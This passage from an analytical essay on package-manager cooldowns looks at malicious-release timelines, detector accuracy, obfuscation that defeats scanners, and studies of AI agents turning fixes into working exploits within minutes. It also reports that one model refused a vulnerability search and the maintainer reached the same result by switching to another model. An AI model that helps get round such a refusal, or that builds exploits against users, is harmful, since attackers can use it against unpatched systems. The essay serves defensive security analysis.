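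A cooldown of less than a day would have been enough to stop the other recent attacks. Datadog Security Labs calculates that 12 hours would have stopped both the axios and Nx attacks, though it calls this an aggressive lower bound and recommends a week. The extra days protect against attacks that take longer to detect, but they also delay fixes.

In Woodruff's tally, eight of ten attacks similarly had windows of less than a week. insanitybit's reply goes through nine targets: xz, Ultralytics, tj-actions, chalk, Nx, Rspack, num2words, Kong and web3.js. Ultralytics was attacked in two separate waves, which probably explains the total of ten. The two attacks that lasted more than a week were on xz, which reaches users through Linux distributions, and on Kong, where attackers replaced a container image for about ten days. Neither was a release on npm or PyPI, so every npm and PyPI attack in the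 tally had a window of less than a week.

Woodruff chose recent, prominent attacks rather than a random sample. That selection suits his claim, in the passage Willison quotes, that cooldowns stop most high-visibility attacks with mass impact, but it does not support a broader claim about all poisoned releases. Even if the sample had been random, eight out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97% for the true share.

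The tally leaves out five of the 2025 and 2026 attacks in the table: the two Shai-Hulud waves, LiteLLM, axios and TanStack. All five probably ended within a week, which would bring the total to 13 out of 15. These later attacks are a useful check on Woodruff's argument because they happened after he made it or at least were not among his examples, though they too are well known because somebody caught them.

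### Attacks that outlast a short wait

The clearest counterexample on npm is event-stream, a small package for handling streams of data. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A volunteer calling himself right9ctrl offered by email to maintain it, and Tarr gave him publishing rights. Nesbitt (2026) observes in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* that users kept relying on a familiar name even though different people could now change the package's contents.

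The new maintainer began with harmless changes. On 9 September he released event-stream 3.3.6 with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was also harmless at the time. A week later he removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0. Anyone reading the current source code would then have found nothing unusual, but projects whose version range stopped below 4.0.0 still received 3.3.6, and flatmap-stream with it.

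The malicious code arrived on 5 October in flatmap-stream 0.1.1. The version range in event-stream accepted this release automatically, so existing users of event-stream received the malware through an indirect dependency, without a new release of event-stream itself.

The attacker had encrypted the malicious code, using the published description of the Copay bitcoin wallet as the key. On any other developer's machine, the decryption failed and nothing happened. When Copay's developers built their application, the decryption succeeded and the malware copied itself into the finished wallet, where it looked for users with large balances and stole their private keys.

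Developers discovered the attack by chance. The malware called an outdated encryption function, which caused newer versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to print a warning. On 20 November, a developer traced the warning to flatmap-stream. npm removed the malicious release on 26 November, 52 days after it appeared.

A seven-day cooldown would have blocked flatmap-stream 0.1.1 only until 12 October, more than five weeks before anyone understood what it was. Keeping it out would have taken a cooldown of almost eight weeks, which would have delayed fixes for known flaws by just as long. A cooldown relies on someone else noticing the harm first, but few people had any chance of noticing this malware sooner, because the attacker had aimed it at a single target and it did nothing on most of the machines that installed it.

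The ctx attack on PyPI needed much less skill. In May 2022 somebody registered the expired domain of the maintainer's email address, requested a password reset and uploaded malicious versions. ctx had gone years without an update, so its users had little reason to look closely at it. The malicious versions stayed online for about ten days, so a fourteen-day cooldown would have blocked the attack.

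A Lobsters discussion of Woodruff's essay helps explain the difference between ctx and axios. One participant said that attacking a popular package reaches many victims at once but is likely to be noticed quickly, while attacking a less popular one reaches fewer victims but gives the attacker more time. If cooldowns remove most of the victims an attacker could reach in the first hours, less popular packages become more attractive targets.

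The same participant guessed that there might be one malicious maintainer for every ten or so packages compromised each year, but admitted to having no hard numbers. The participant said that such a maintainer has unlimited time to act. The event-stream attack and the xz backdoor both fit that description.

Some attacks get past a cooldown of any length. Nesbitt describes the December 2023 attack on Ledger Connect Kit, a library for connecting web applications to cryptocurrency wallets. The affected applications contained a small loader that fetched the latest version of the library each time it ran, so their users received the malicious version without any developer installing an update.

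The attackers on Trivy instead moved existing version tags of its GitHub Action to malicious code. A build that requested the same version as the day before received different software. A tool that calculates age from the version tag would treat the malicious code as an old release and apply no wait. Schneider recommends referring to a component by its commit hash, which an attacker cannot point to different code.

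### Detection is not removal

Accounts of an attack often give a single figure for how long it lasted. That figure may cover the time until the attack was first detected or until the release was removed, which can be much later.

| Attack | First detection or report | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 6 minutes (automated), about 30 minutes (public report) | Several hours |
| axios | About 40 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |
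| LiteLLM | A little over an hour | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| event-stream | 46 days | 52 days |

The TanStack attack lasted longer than the half hour it took for a public report to appear. Anyone who ran an ordinary install an hour later could still have received the malware. Detection protects only people who hear about it or whose tools use the scanner that found the malware, and everyone else depends on the registry to remove it.

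The delay after detection has different causes from the delay before it. The axios attacker kept deleting warnings, and only a contributor with another account could keep warning users. TanStack's maintainers knew about the attack but couldn't remove the releases because npm doesn't allow withdrawing packages that others depend on. Better scanners would not have shortened the delay after detection in either incident.

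For a project with a cooldown, the time of removal matters more than the time of detection. The model defines S(d) by detection, which is close enough when removal follows within hours and the cooldown lasts days. The difference would matter for a cooldown of only a few hours. A four-hour cooldown could have ended while the TanStack releases were still online, even though they were detected in half an hour.

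Removing a malicious release does not end the harm for people who have already installed it. A developer's lockfile may still name it, and a company's package cache may still hold a copy. The attackers also keep whatever they stole. In the Nx attack of August 2025, the packages were online for roughly four hours, and revoking the attackers' access took another hour. Nesbitt reports that credentials stolen from an Nx contributor in a separate attack in May 2026 helped attackers release a malicious extension a week later. The time a release spends online therefore indicates who could still become infected, but it is a poor guide to how long the consequences last.

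### Attacks missing from the record

Incident reports cover only attacks that people have discovered, so any tally leaves out poisoned releases that are still undetected. A count of npm attacks made in mid-November 2018 would have missed event-stream, although its malware had been online for six weeks. A list of attacks from 2026 will likewise omit any that people discover in 2027, and those will tend to have lasted longest.

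Undiscovered attacks could change the estimate substantially. If there were five of similar importance in addition to Woodruff's ten, a seven-day cooldown would have stopped eight of fifteen attacks, or 53%, instead of 80%. Nobody knows how many undiscovered attacks there are, and studying the ten more carefully would not reveal the number.

Luck also affects which attacks people catch early. TanStack's malware was conspicuous because it broke the project's tests, and Linsley wrote that a more careful attacker could have published silently for hours longer. The attacker had also copied published code for reading the token out of memory, including a comment that credited its source, which made the malware easier to recognise. Shai-Hulud publicly posted what it stole. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid all of this, and so would be less likely to appear in the record.

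Published reports also leave out some quick detections. When a scanner finds crude malware in an obscure package and the registry deletes it within minutes, there may be no victims and nobody to write a postmortem. This omission pushes the estimate the other way. It is unlikely to cancel the bias for the kind of attack that worries most projects, a poisoned release of a package they already use, because quick detections of those attacks tend to attract attention.

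Lobsters participants also discussed insanitybit's objection that the data predate the defence. One agreed that this biases the estimate, but replied that all defences weaken over time and that the 80–90% figure described past attacks and was not meant to hold permanently. Others thought the practice would be worthwhile even if it stopped only four in ten attacks. In the model, whether it would be worthwhile depends on how much the flaw term rises during the same wait, which they did not try to estimate.

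The 2026 attacks offer limited evidence about how attackers have adapted to cooldowns. Package managers began adding cooldowns in September 2025, but the poisoned releases of LiteLLM, axios and TanStack still acted immediately and stayed available for only hours. Either the attackers did not expect most targets to wait, or they found enough victims among those that did not. Neither explanation would hold if nearly every project had a cooldown. For now, the incident reports support a wait of one to three days against fast, noisy attacks on popular packages, but they provide almost no basis for estimating how many quiet attacks would get past that wait.

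## Registry measurements of how malicious releases are detected

Incident reports cover a few dozen attacks in detail, while registries and security databases hold records of many thousands of malicious packages. Despite their number, these records are of limited use for estimating S(d), the share of poisoned releases still undetected at age d, because most concern packages that attackers created from scratch and few include when anyone noticed the malware.

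### The evidence behind the three-day default

When GitHub gave Dependabot a three-day default cooldown in July 2026, it cited its own Advisory Database. In the year ending May 2026, GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malware on npm, up from roughly 6,200 the year before. That is about 18 newly catalogued malicious packages a day. The count indicates how common malware is on npm, but GitHub gave no distribution of detection times, so the share of malicious releases removed within one, three or seven days can't be calculated from its figures. The count also covers only npm, while the default applies to every ecosystem that Dependabot supports.

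The argument about timing rests on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. GitHub does not name the review's author, but the description matches a developer's blog post, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash.pages.dev). The developer estimated how long each attack lasted and whether a seven-day wait would have helped. The wait would have blocked 11 attacks and reduced exposure in two more. It would not have helped with the other eight, five of which did not involve malicious registry releases. The developer chose incidents that other developers would have heard of and says the review is not a controlled study.

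The same estimates support a three-day wait less strongly than a seven-day one. Three days would clearly have blocked eight of the 11 cases. It would have missed torchtriton, a poisoned dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch that stayed up for about five days, and the result for the other two is unclear. The eight include the attack on Trivy, but the attackers moved version tags, which could have defeated an age check.

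### How long poisoned releases stay online

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides better timing data. It reconstructs 12 attacks on established packages, ten on npm and two on PyPI, each carried out by publishing with a maintainer's stolen account or token. The attacks produced 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours.

A one-day cooldown with no exceptions would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown 40. Santos-Grueiro did not test three days, but a three-day cooldown would also have kept out 40, because every release with a known removal time was removed within 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. In the model's terms, S(1) is about 0.12 and S(3) is about 0.02, while the example assumed 0.1 for S(3).

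Those figures look more precise than they are, because releases from one attack tend to disappear together. A one-day cooldown would have kept out every malicious release in ten of the 12 attacks, a rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 95%. Santos-Grueiro also included only attacks that an advisory or postmortem attributes to stolen credentials. This excludes undiscovered attacks and event-stream, where the maintainer gave the attacker publishing rights.

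Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used GitHub's advisories to reach a longer figure, recommending a minimum age of eight days. He combined detection times with download counts to give more weight to malware in popular packages. He expects an eight-day wait to have "little to no negative impact on developers". In the model, that holds only for projects where attackers are unlikely to exploit a flaw within eight days.

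### What the recorded times measure

A database may record when somebody reported a package, when the registry removed it or when an advisory came out, and these dates can be days apart. Santos-Grueiro notes that advisories often follow removal, so estimates based on advisory dates can overstate how long malware stayed in the registry.

PyPI (2025) reports that its staff handled 66% of the more than 2,000 malware reports they received in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day. These times start at the report, so they exclude how long the malware went unnoticed. An earlier review by PyPI (2024) also charted the time from a project's creation to the first report, and found that malware's total time online had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes. One report took 6,000 minutes, or just over four days, because it arrived over the Fourth of July weekend, and a short cooldown can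 expire during such a delay.

Attackers sometimes withdraw their own malicious packages, so a removal does not always mean that somebody detected the malware. Xygeni's *Risky Business* describes an npm operator who published nine malicious packages over 15 days in August and withdrew eight of them, the quickest after 17 minutes. Unrelated attackers withdrew seven other packages after a median of 37.8 minutes. Xygeni sells security tools, but the point applies to any dataset built from removal times. Some very short lifetimes reflect attackers hiding their activity, although a cooldown still blocks these packages.

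At the other extreme, some malware goes undetected for years, so no practical cooldown would stop it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, an early survey of malicious packages, found one that was not detected until 1,216 days after an attacker took over an abandoned npm package. *CHASE* (2026) cites a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

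### How accurate the detectors are

Automated detectors find much of this malware. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign package versions. The malicious versions, which three experts reviewed, came from academic collections and from mirrors that still held files npm had deleted. The benign versions came from npm's most downloaded packages.

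The table gives recall and precision for five of the tools. Recall is the share of malicious packages that a tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious.

| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static mode) | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| GENIE | Looks for several kinds of system data going to one web address | 99.8% | 46.1% |
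| GuardDog | Applies rules, some of which trace data to the network | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code in three rounds | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| IntelGuard | Asks a language model to compare the code with known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% |

The researchers attribute these differences to harmless and malicious packages calling the same functions. Build scripts and backdoors both run shell commands, for example. Packj flags any package with such a capability, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags more than 6,200 of the benign packages. GENIE requires much stronger evidence and misses simpler thefts.

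SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet their recall differed by 49 percentage points. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own findings, and as a result the model often rejected correct ones. IntelGuard first retrieves similar cases from a collection drawn from more than 8,000 threat reports. Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial service may perform better than their version.

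Results also vary greatly between datasets. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested GuardDog on Python packages. When allowed to flag 1% of benign packages, GuardDog caught only 6.6% of the malware.

### False alarms at registry volume

About half the packages in these benchmarks are malicious. On a live registry, almost none are, and this changes what an alert means.

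Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 releases from PyPI over 37 days in the spring of 2025 and identified 216 as malicious. That works out at roughly 2,480 benign releases and six malicious ones a day. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 benign npm packages, or 1.5%. If it did equally well on PyPI, the daily result would be:

`false alarms: 2,480 × 0.015 ≈ 37`

`malware found: 6 × 0.94 ≈ 5.6`

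About seven of every eight alerts would be false, although the same tool had a precision of 98% in the benchmark. The real share of false alerts might be lower, because popular packages tend to trigger more false alarms than ordinary ones, but false alarms would have to fall to less than about a seventh of the estimated number before most alerts were correct.

Montaruli and colleagues built their own detector for malicious releases. It counts features of the code, such as sensitive function calls and signs of disguised text, and a machine-learning model turns the counts into a score. Operators set the score threshold for raising an alert. The table shows the results at four thresholds on the 37 days of releases.

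| Benign releases flagged, at most | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 of 216 | 9,152 | 247 |
| 1% | 180 of 216 | 781 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 92 of 216 | 81 | 2.2 |
| 0.05% | 77 of 216 | 35 | 0.9 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms, but it missed 57% of the malware. Checking the false alarms would take 15 minutes a week at roughly a minute per alert, which is less than the 20 or so minutes that PyPI's maintainers had told other researchers they could spare. PyPI tried scanning in 2020 and gave it up two years later because of the number of false positives.

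In a similar trial, *MalGuard*, another detector for Python packages, flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were test packages that users had uploaded, and six were pranks. Reviewers examined only the flagged packages, so the trial did not measure how much malware *MalGuard* missed.

### New malicious packages and poisoned releases

Most of the malware in these studies arrived in new packages. For example, an attacker may give a package a name similar to that of a popular one and hope that somebody mistypes. A cooldown blocks such a package while it is new, but its main purpose is to block malicious releases of packages that a project already uses.

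Santos-Grueiro's census of npm advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 counts 1,654 established packages that attackers poisoned. A package qualifies as established if it had at least three apparently clean versions that were at least 30 days old when the first malicious one appeared. GitHub published about 12,700 npm malware advisories in just two of those years, so established packages account for at most about 13% of the total. The 1,654 packages are far from independent cases, because they belong to only 33 incidents, or one every five or six weeks.

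A single campaign can dominate the counts of new packages too. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports 394,877 new malicious packages that quarter, nearly 89% of the year's total, and attributes the surge largely to one automated campaign. A detector that recognised that campaign's code would score very well on the year's malware but might still miss an attack like the axios compromise.

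Detection times for new packages are weak evidence of how quickly poisoned releases of popular packages are caught, because an obscure new package has few users who might notice a problem. For rarely updated or abandoned packages, the long lifetimes of obscure malware are probably the better guide.

Recall measured on new malicious packages is also a poor guide to recall on poisoned releases. A new malicious package often contains little besides malware, but a poisoned release may contain years of legitimate code and one small change. In the axios attack, the malware came in through an added dependency, so a scanner that examined only the axios source files would have found nothing malicious. Comparing a release with its predecessor can help, since a new dependency in a stable library stands out. Guo and colleagues list two detectors that work from differences in code, but neither was publicly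 available, so their comparison omits this approach, which is the best suited to poisoned releases.

Montaruli and colleagues came closest to testing the case that matters for cooldowns. For 37 days, they monitored 1,596 releases of the 584 Python packages that a multinational company used, with the detector set to its 10% level. It raised 46 false alarms, which is 1.24 a day and under 3% of the releases. A company can therefore handle the alerts from a much more sensitive scanner than a registry can. However, nobody attacked any of those packages during the trial, so it couldn't measure the chance of catching a malicious release.

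### Scanning before publication

The same trade-off applies to the five-minute scans of new releases that npm introduced in July 2026. GitHub lets the publisher of a blocked release appeal in some cases, but has not said how often the scans are wrong.

Legitimate security tools can cause false alarms because they may contain the same code as malware. npm now requires their maintainers to declare such content in the package's metadata and include a file explaining its purpose. A declaration can trigger additional scans and does not guarantee publication. Later versions must keep the declaration, and maintainers must publish with two-factor authentication, which makes it harder for someone with only a stolen token to publish a malicious release of a security tool.

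A false alarm at this stage can do more harm than one from a company's own scanner, because if npm holds an urgent fix for review, nobody can install it, as with a strict upload queue. npm therefore has a reason to block a release only when it is fairly sure the release is malicious, and the PyPI trial suggests how much malware such caution can let through. Malicious releases still reached npm's users in August and October 2026.

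Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malware in their collection made no attempt to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of scanning before publication. Their samples date from before npm's scans began. If that explanation is right, attackers now have a reason to put more effort into evasion, and they can tell from a blocked release which version of their code failed.

### Shared malware records

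When one organisation detects a malicious release, it can help protect others by alerting them before the registry removes it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has run a public database of malicious packages since October 2023 to share such detections. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2026) counts more than 238,000 reports in the database and lists Amazon, Google and several security companies among the contributors.

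GitHub now imports these reports into its Advisory Database and has extended its malware alerts from npm to eight ecosystems, including PyPI. *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub publishes the imported advisories without human review because waiting days for review would help the attacker. Only projects that turn on the alerts receive them. An alert can also reveal a malicious version that a developer installed before the registry removed it.

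When reports are published automatically, a false one about a popular package could alarm thousands of projects at once, and they might refuse an urgent fix that the package had just released. The shared database keeps a folder of reports that contributors have withdrawn, so errors do happen. GitHub halts an entire import if it contains more advisories than a set limit, records where each advisory came from, and can undo a whole batch.

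There is also less independent checking than the number of sources suggests. More than half of the new npm reports added to the shared database each month originally came from GitHub, so GitHub's importer discards them.

### Whether AI scanning could shorten the wait

Scanning speed is no longer much of an obstacle. SocketAI, the slowest tool for which Guo and colleagues published a time, took 146 seconds per package. PyPI receives about 100 releases an hour, so five copies running in parallel could keep up. To reduce computation, Guo and colleagues suggest screening every package with GuardDog, which takes under three seconds each, and using a language model to check only the packages GuardDog flags.

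Faster detection would shorten only part of the time that malware stays online. In the LiteLLM attack, nearly half of that time came after the first report, according to PyPI (2026). An instant and perfectly accurate scanner would have removed only the delay before that report. To remove the rest, PyPI would have had to act on the scanner's results without waiting for a person, which is reasonable only if false alarms are very rare.

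Better scanning could change the best policy even if it caught only malware that others would soon have found anyway. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a scan before publication blocks half of all poisoned releases, and that every blocked release would otherwise have been found within three days. The expected loss without a cooldown falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The loss with a three-day cooldown stays at 0.006, because it comes from delayed fixes and from malware that goes undetected for longer than three days, and the scan changes neither. With these invented numbers, not waiting becomes slightly better, even though the scanner catches no sophisticated attacks.

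Nobody has shown that a scanner can block half of the poisoned releases of trusted packages with an acceptable number of false alarms. In a few small experiments reported in Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity*, the AI model Claude quickly recognised readable malicious code from the Nx attack, but its success depended on the payload. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a detector that gives a language model patterns learned from other tools' mistakes. The detector raised two false alarms in a benchmark where existing tools raised about 2,000, and it found 219 malicious packages that PyPI had missed. These results again mostly test detection of malicious packages in general, rather than of small changes to trusted ones. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1 mini, which IntelGuard used to get its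 score, so published recall figures probably understate what a scanner could achieve today.

### How detectors age

Detectors can lose accuracy as malware changes, even if the detectors stay the same. In the npm comparison, one variant of SAP, a machine-learning tool, caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. Malicious code had become simpler, with the average number of sensitive function calls per package falling from 12.5 to 6.8, so it looked more like ordinary software. GuardDog recovered from a similar dip after its developers updated its rules. IntelGuard stayed above 91% for every period from 2021 onwards, which the researchers credit to its comparisons with known cases.

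Deliberate evasion can cause a much sharper fall. Montaruli and colleagues disguised the code of malicious Python packages without changing the harm it did, for example by encoding web addresses or splitting commands into pieces. An automated search chose the changes that best fooled each detector. The recall of their best model fell from 95% to 24%, with 1% of benign packages flagged in both cases. After they trained it on disguised examples, recall recovered to 87%, but the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training.

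Real attackers seldom combined these techniques. In an earlier 80-day sample from PyPI, only 12% of the malicious packages the researchers detected used more than one. An attacker with a stolen token for a popular package has more reason to combine them than someone who uploads hundreds of disposable packages. Such an attacker can also test a malicious release against GuardDog and other public scanners before publishing it.

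## How fast AI turns a flaw or its fix into an attack

The other half of the formula is E(d), the chance that attackers use a flaw against a project while it waits d days to install the fix. The earlier example used invented values of 5% and 30% for a three-day wait. Experiments show that AI agents can often turn a fix into a demonstration of the flaw within minutes, for a few dollars. Some real attacks begin within hours of a fix, or even before it. But these results concern the first attack anywhere, which is much more likely than an attack on one particular project, as measured by E(d).

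### What a fix gives away

A public fix narrows an attacker's search. Suppose a new version adds a check that a user owns a document before the program displays it. Attackers can then see which function in the old version lacks the check. Without the fix, they would have to search the whole program for a flaw that might not exist.

Linux developers have tried to limit this problem by fixing some flaws quietly in public and explaining the danger only to a closed list of engineers. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how this failed in spring 2026. Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes for a vulnerability called Copy Fail were insufficient and shared a patch the same day, hoping that outsiders would not grasp its importance for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its security implications and published them.

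A fix for one program can also expose users of another. In June 2026, *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted researchers who said that any capable AI model could turn the public fixes for a web server flaw into a working exploit. The researchers had used those fixes to discover that three other server programs (Microsoft's IIS, Envoy and Pingora) were also vulnerable. Users of the other program may be at risk before they have a fix to install, whether or not they use a cooldown.

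Even a short description of a flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues that tested an agent built on GPT-4. The agent exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

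### Experiments with known flaws

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent can work back from a fix to the flaw. They took 100 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating attacks on the kernel. For each one, their system prepared a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the fix. The agent received the fix, tools for reading and debugging the code, and up to ten hours. It had no internet access, so it could not look up existing exploits. An attempt counted as a success if the agent's program crashed the kernel. For the main model, the researchers also checked by hand that the right flaw had caused each crash.

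With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent reproduced 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run. Successful attempts took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average, and the slowest took 34 minutes. Including the failures, the run cost about $400, or roughly $7 for each flaw reproduced. GPT-5.1 Codex, at a lower reasoning setting, reproduced 47. When the researchers repeated the run with the stronger model and kept retrying the failures, the total rose to 64.

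Real attackers face a harder task in some respects. Researchers had already shown that all 100 flaws were exploitable, and the agent did not have to pick out the security fixes from many ordinary changes, as an attacker watching a busy project would. Crashing a machine is also much easier than taking control of it, and the test kernels included a tool that detects memory errors as soon as they happen, which makes a crash more likely.

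A second study, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), covered a much wider range of software, including registry packages such as sqlparse from PyPI. Its system, CVE-GENIE, starts from a CVE entry and collects the vulnerable code, the fix and any published advisories. Separate agents, running on different language models, then rebuild the vulnerable program, write an exploit and a test that checks whether the exploit works.

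| | *Patch-to-PoC* | CVE-GENIE |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 100 in the Linux kernel, disclosed 2023–2025 | 841 in many kinds of software, published June 2024–May 2025 |
| Starting information | The fix | The CVE entry and whatever it links to |
| Success means | A kernel crash | An exploit that passes an automated check |
| Success rate | 56% in one run | 51% |
| Average cost per flaw | $4.02, including failures | $2.77 |

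CVE-GENIE's 428 successes spanned 267 projects and 22 programming languages, so the ability is not limited to a few familiar kinds of flaw. How the researchers divided the work mattered a great deal. Working alone, OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of its time, did not complete the whole process for any flaw.

CVE-GENIE is weaker evidence than *Patch-to-PoC* about the first hours after a fix, because some advisories already include a demonstration of the attack, while an attacker at that stage may have only the changed code. Both studies still show how little effort the work now takes. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws by hand, or about ten hours per flaw.

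### What newer models have changed

GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out in November 2025, and o3 is older. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, a much stronger model. The group found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them. Exploitation matters more to a project deciding how long to hold back a fix, because the fix already shows attackers where to look.

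Some maintainers have nevertheless seen a sharp rise in the number of flaws found. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says about three quarters of them contain something that needs attention. If other projects are seeing the same rise, the chance that a release fixes an exploitable flaw (`p_v` in the formula) is rising too. A plain cooldown would then do more harm, even if attackers were no faster than before.

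### Attacks on npm and PyPI packages

React2Shell is the most serious recent case on npm. It was a flaw in the server-side part of React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. It let anyone on the internet run code on a vulnerable server without logging in, and it also affected Next.js, a popular framework built on React. The maintainers disclosed and fixed the flaw on 3 December 2025, and Amazon reported that groups linked to China tried to exploit it within hours.

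According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which uses data from the company's firewall network, the number of IP addresses sending React2Shell attacks grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth. At a steady rate, the number would have more than doubled every day. A project that waited three days to install the fix would have avoided most of this growth, while one that waited a week would have been exposed to all of it.

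Next.js released further security fixes in October 2026. Its users install it from npm, so a cooldown without an exemption would have delayed those fixes too.

Madhavapeddy also mentions two PyPI packages that attackers targeted in 2026. The first attempt against marimo, a Python notebook, came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a demonstration of the attack. The first attempt against Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came after 20 hours. If the fix and the advisory appeared together, even a one-day cooldown would still have been running when attackers first targeted each package.

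Dependabot's three-day default wait would not have delayed these fixes once the advisories were published, because it exempts security updates. Projects that rely on a package manager without such an exemption would have had to notice the danger and override the wait themselves.

### Faster attacks on other software

The quickest attempted attack in these accounts followed a fix to cohttp, a web server library written in the programming language OCaml and installed from OCaml's registry, opam. Someone using Claude Fable found a flaw that could expose files outside the folder a server was supposed to share, and reported it privately. On 14 August 2026, Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain cohttp, opened a public pull request with a fix so that more people could review it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw.

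Before examining the fix in detail, he had asked his AI agent to look for this general kind of problem in the code. Claude Fable refused because of its security safeguards, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems, and his agent built an exploit that worked on a local server in under a minute. He concludes that keeping the details secret no longer protects users, since an attacker's agent needs only a rough idea of where to look.

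The ten-minute figure should be treated with some caution because automated scanners try flaws of this general kind on websites all the time, so some of the requests may have had nothing to do with the pull request. None of them is evidence of a break-in. But if attackers did react to the pull request, they had about a week before users could install the fix, because Madhavapeddy didn't announce cohttp 6.3.0 until 22 August. In *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, the maintainers asked users to upgrade as soon as possible. A three-day cooldown would have added three days to the wait.

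WordPress, the website software, had a similar emergency a month earlier. On 17 July 2026 its security team released fixes for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard installation without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw about an hour and a half later. The firewall company Wordfence released protection the same day. Its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) advised owners of affected sites to check immediately that they had the new version.

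The table compares these cases with PHP2Shell, the best-known emergency of October 2026.

| Case | Source of the software | Starting point | First reported attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| React2Shell | npm | Disclosure and fix | Within hours |
| marimo | PyPI | Advisory | 9 hours later |
| Langflow | PyPI | Advisory | 20 hours later |
| cohttp | opam | Public pull request | About 10 minutes later |
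| WordPress | WordPress's own updates | Fixed release | About 90 minutes later |
| PHP2Shell | PHP project and Linux distributions | Fixed release | Four days earlier |

Only the first three cases in the table concern npm or PyPI packages. The other three show how quickly attackers can act, but a cooldown on npm or PyPI would not have delayed those fixes. People wrote about all six because attackers moved fast. A flaw that attackers ignored for a month would attract little attention, so the typical time to an attack is probably much longer than the times in the table.

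### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) places them among several flaws that AI discovered in a month that became known as "Black October", and asks whether the response was an overreaction.

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon traced the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October. Details and a demonstration leaked on 20 October, and PHP released its fixes at 14:00 UTC the next day. By then, CrowdSec had blocked requests from 18 addresses, although its detection rule had been running for less than four hours.

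Many more attempts followed, but few if any succeeded at first. On 22 October Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, counted millions. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet. The next day, Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported that dozens of experts knew of no successful attack and that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim.

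Judging by CrowdSec's records, most of these people seem to have been testing. From 21 to 25 October, its network recorded PHP2Shell requests from 1,187 addresses, half of which sent only one request. The known attacks need several requests to the same server, but only 24 addresses sent ten or more to a single sensor. The number of new addresses peaked at 612 on the second day and settled at about 130 a day over the weekend, whereas React2Shell attacks had kept increasing.

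Of the 405 addresses that sent requests in one five-hour period on 22 October, 72% had also sent React2Shell attacks in the previous 90 days. Attackers with machines ready for one flaw can redirect them to the next within hours, so attacks are becoming faster to organise as well as to write. In this case, the attackers had the machines but no reliable exploit for an ordinary PHP installation.

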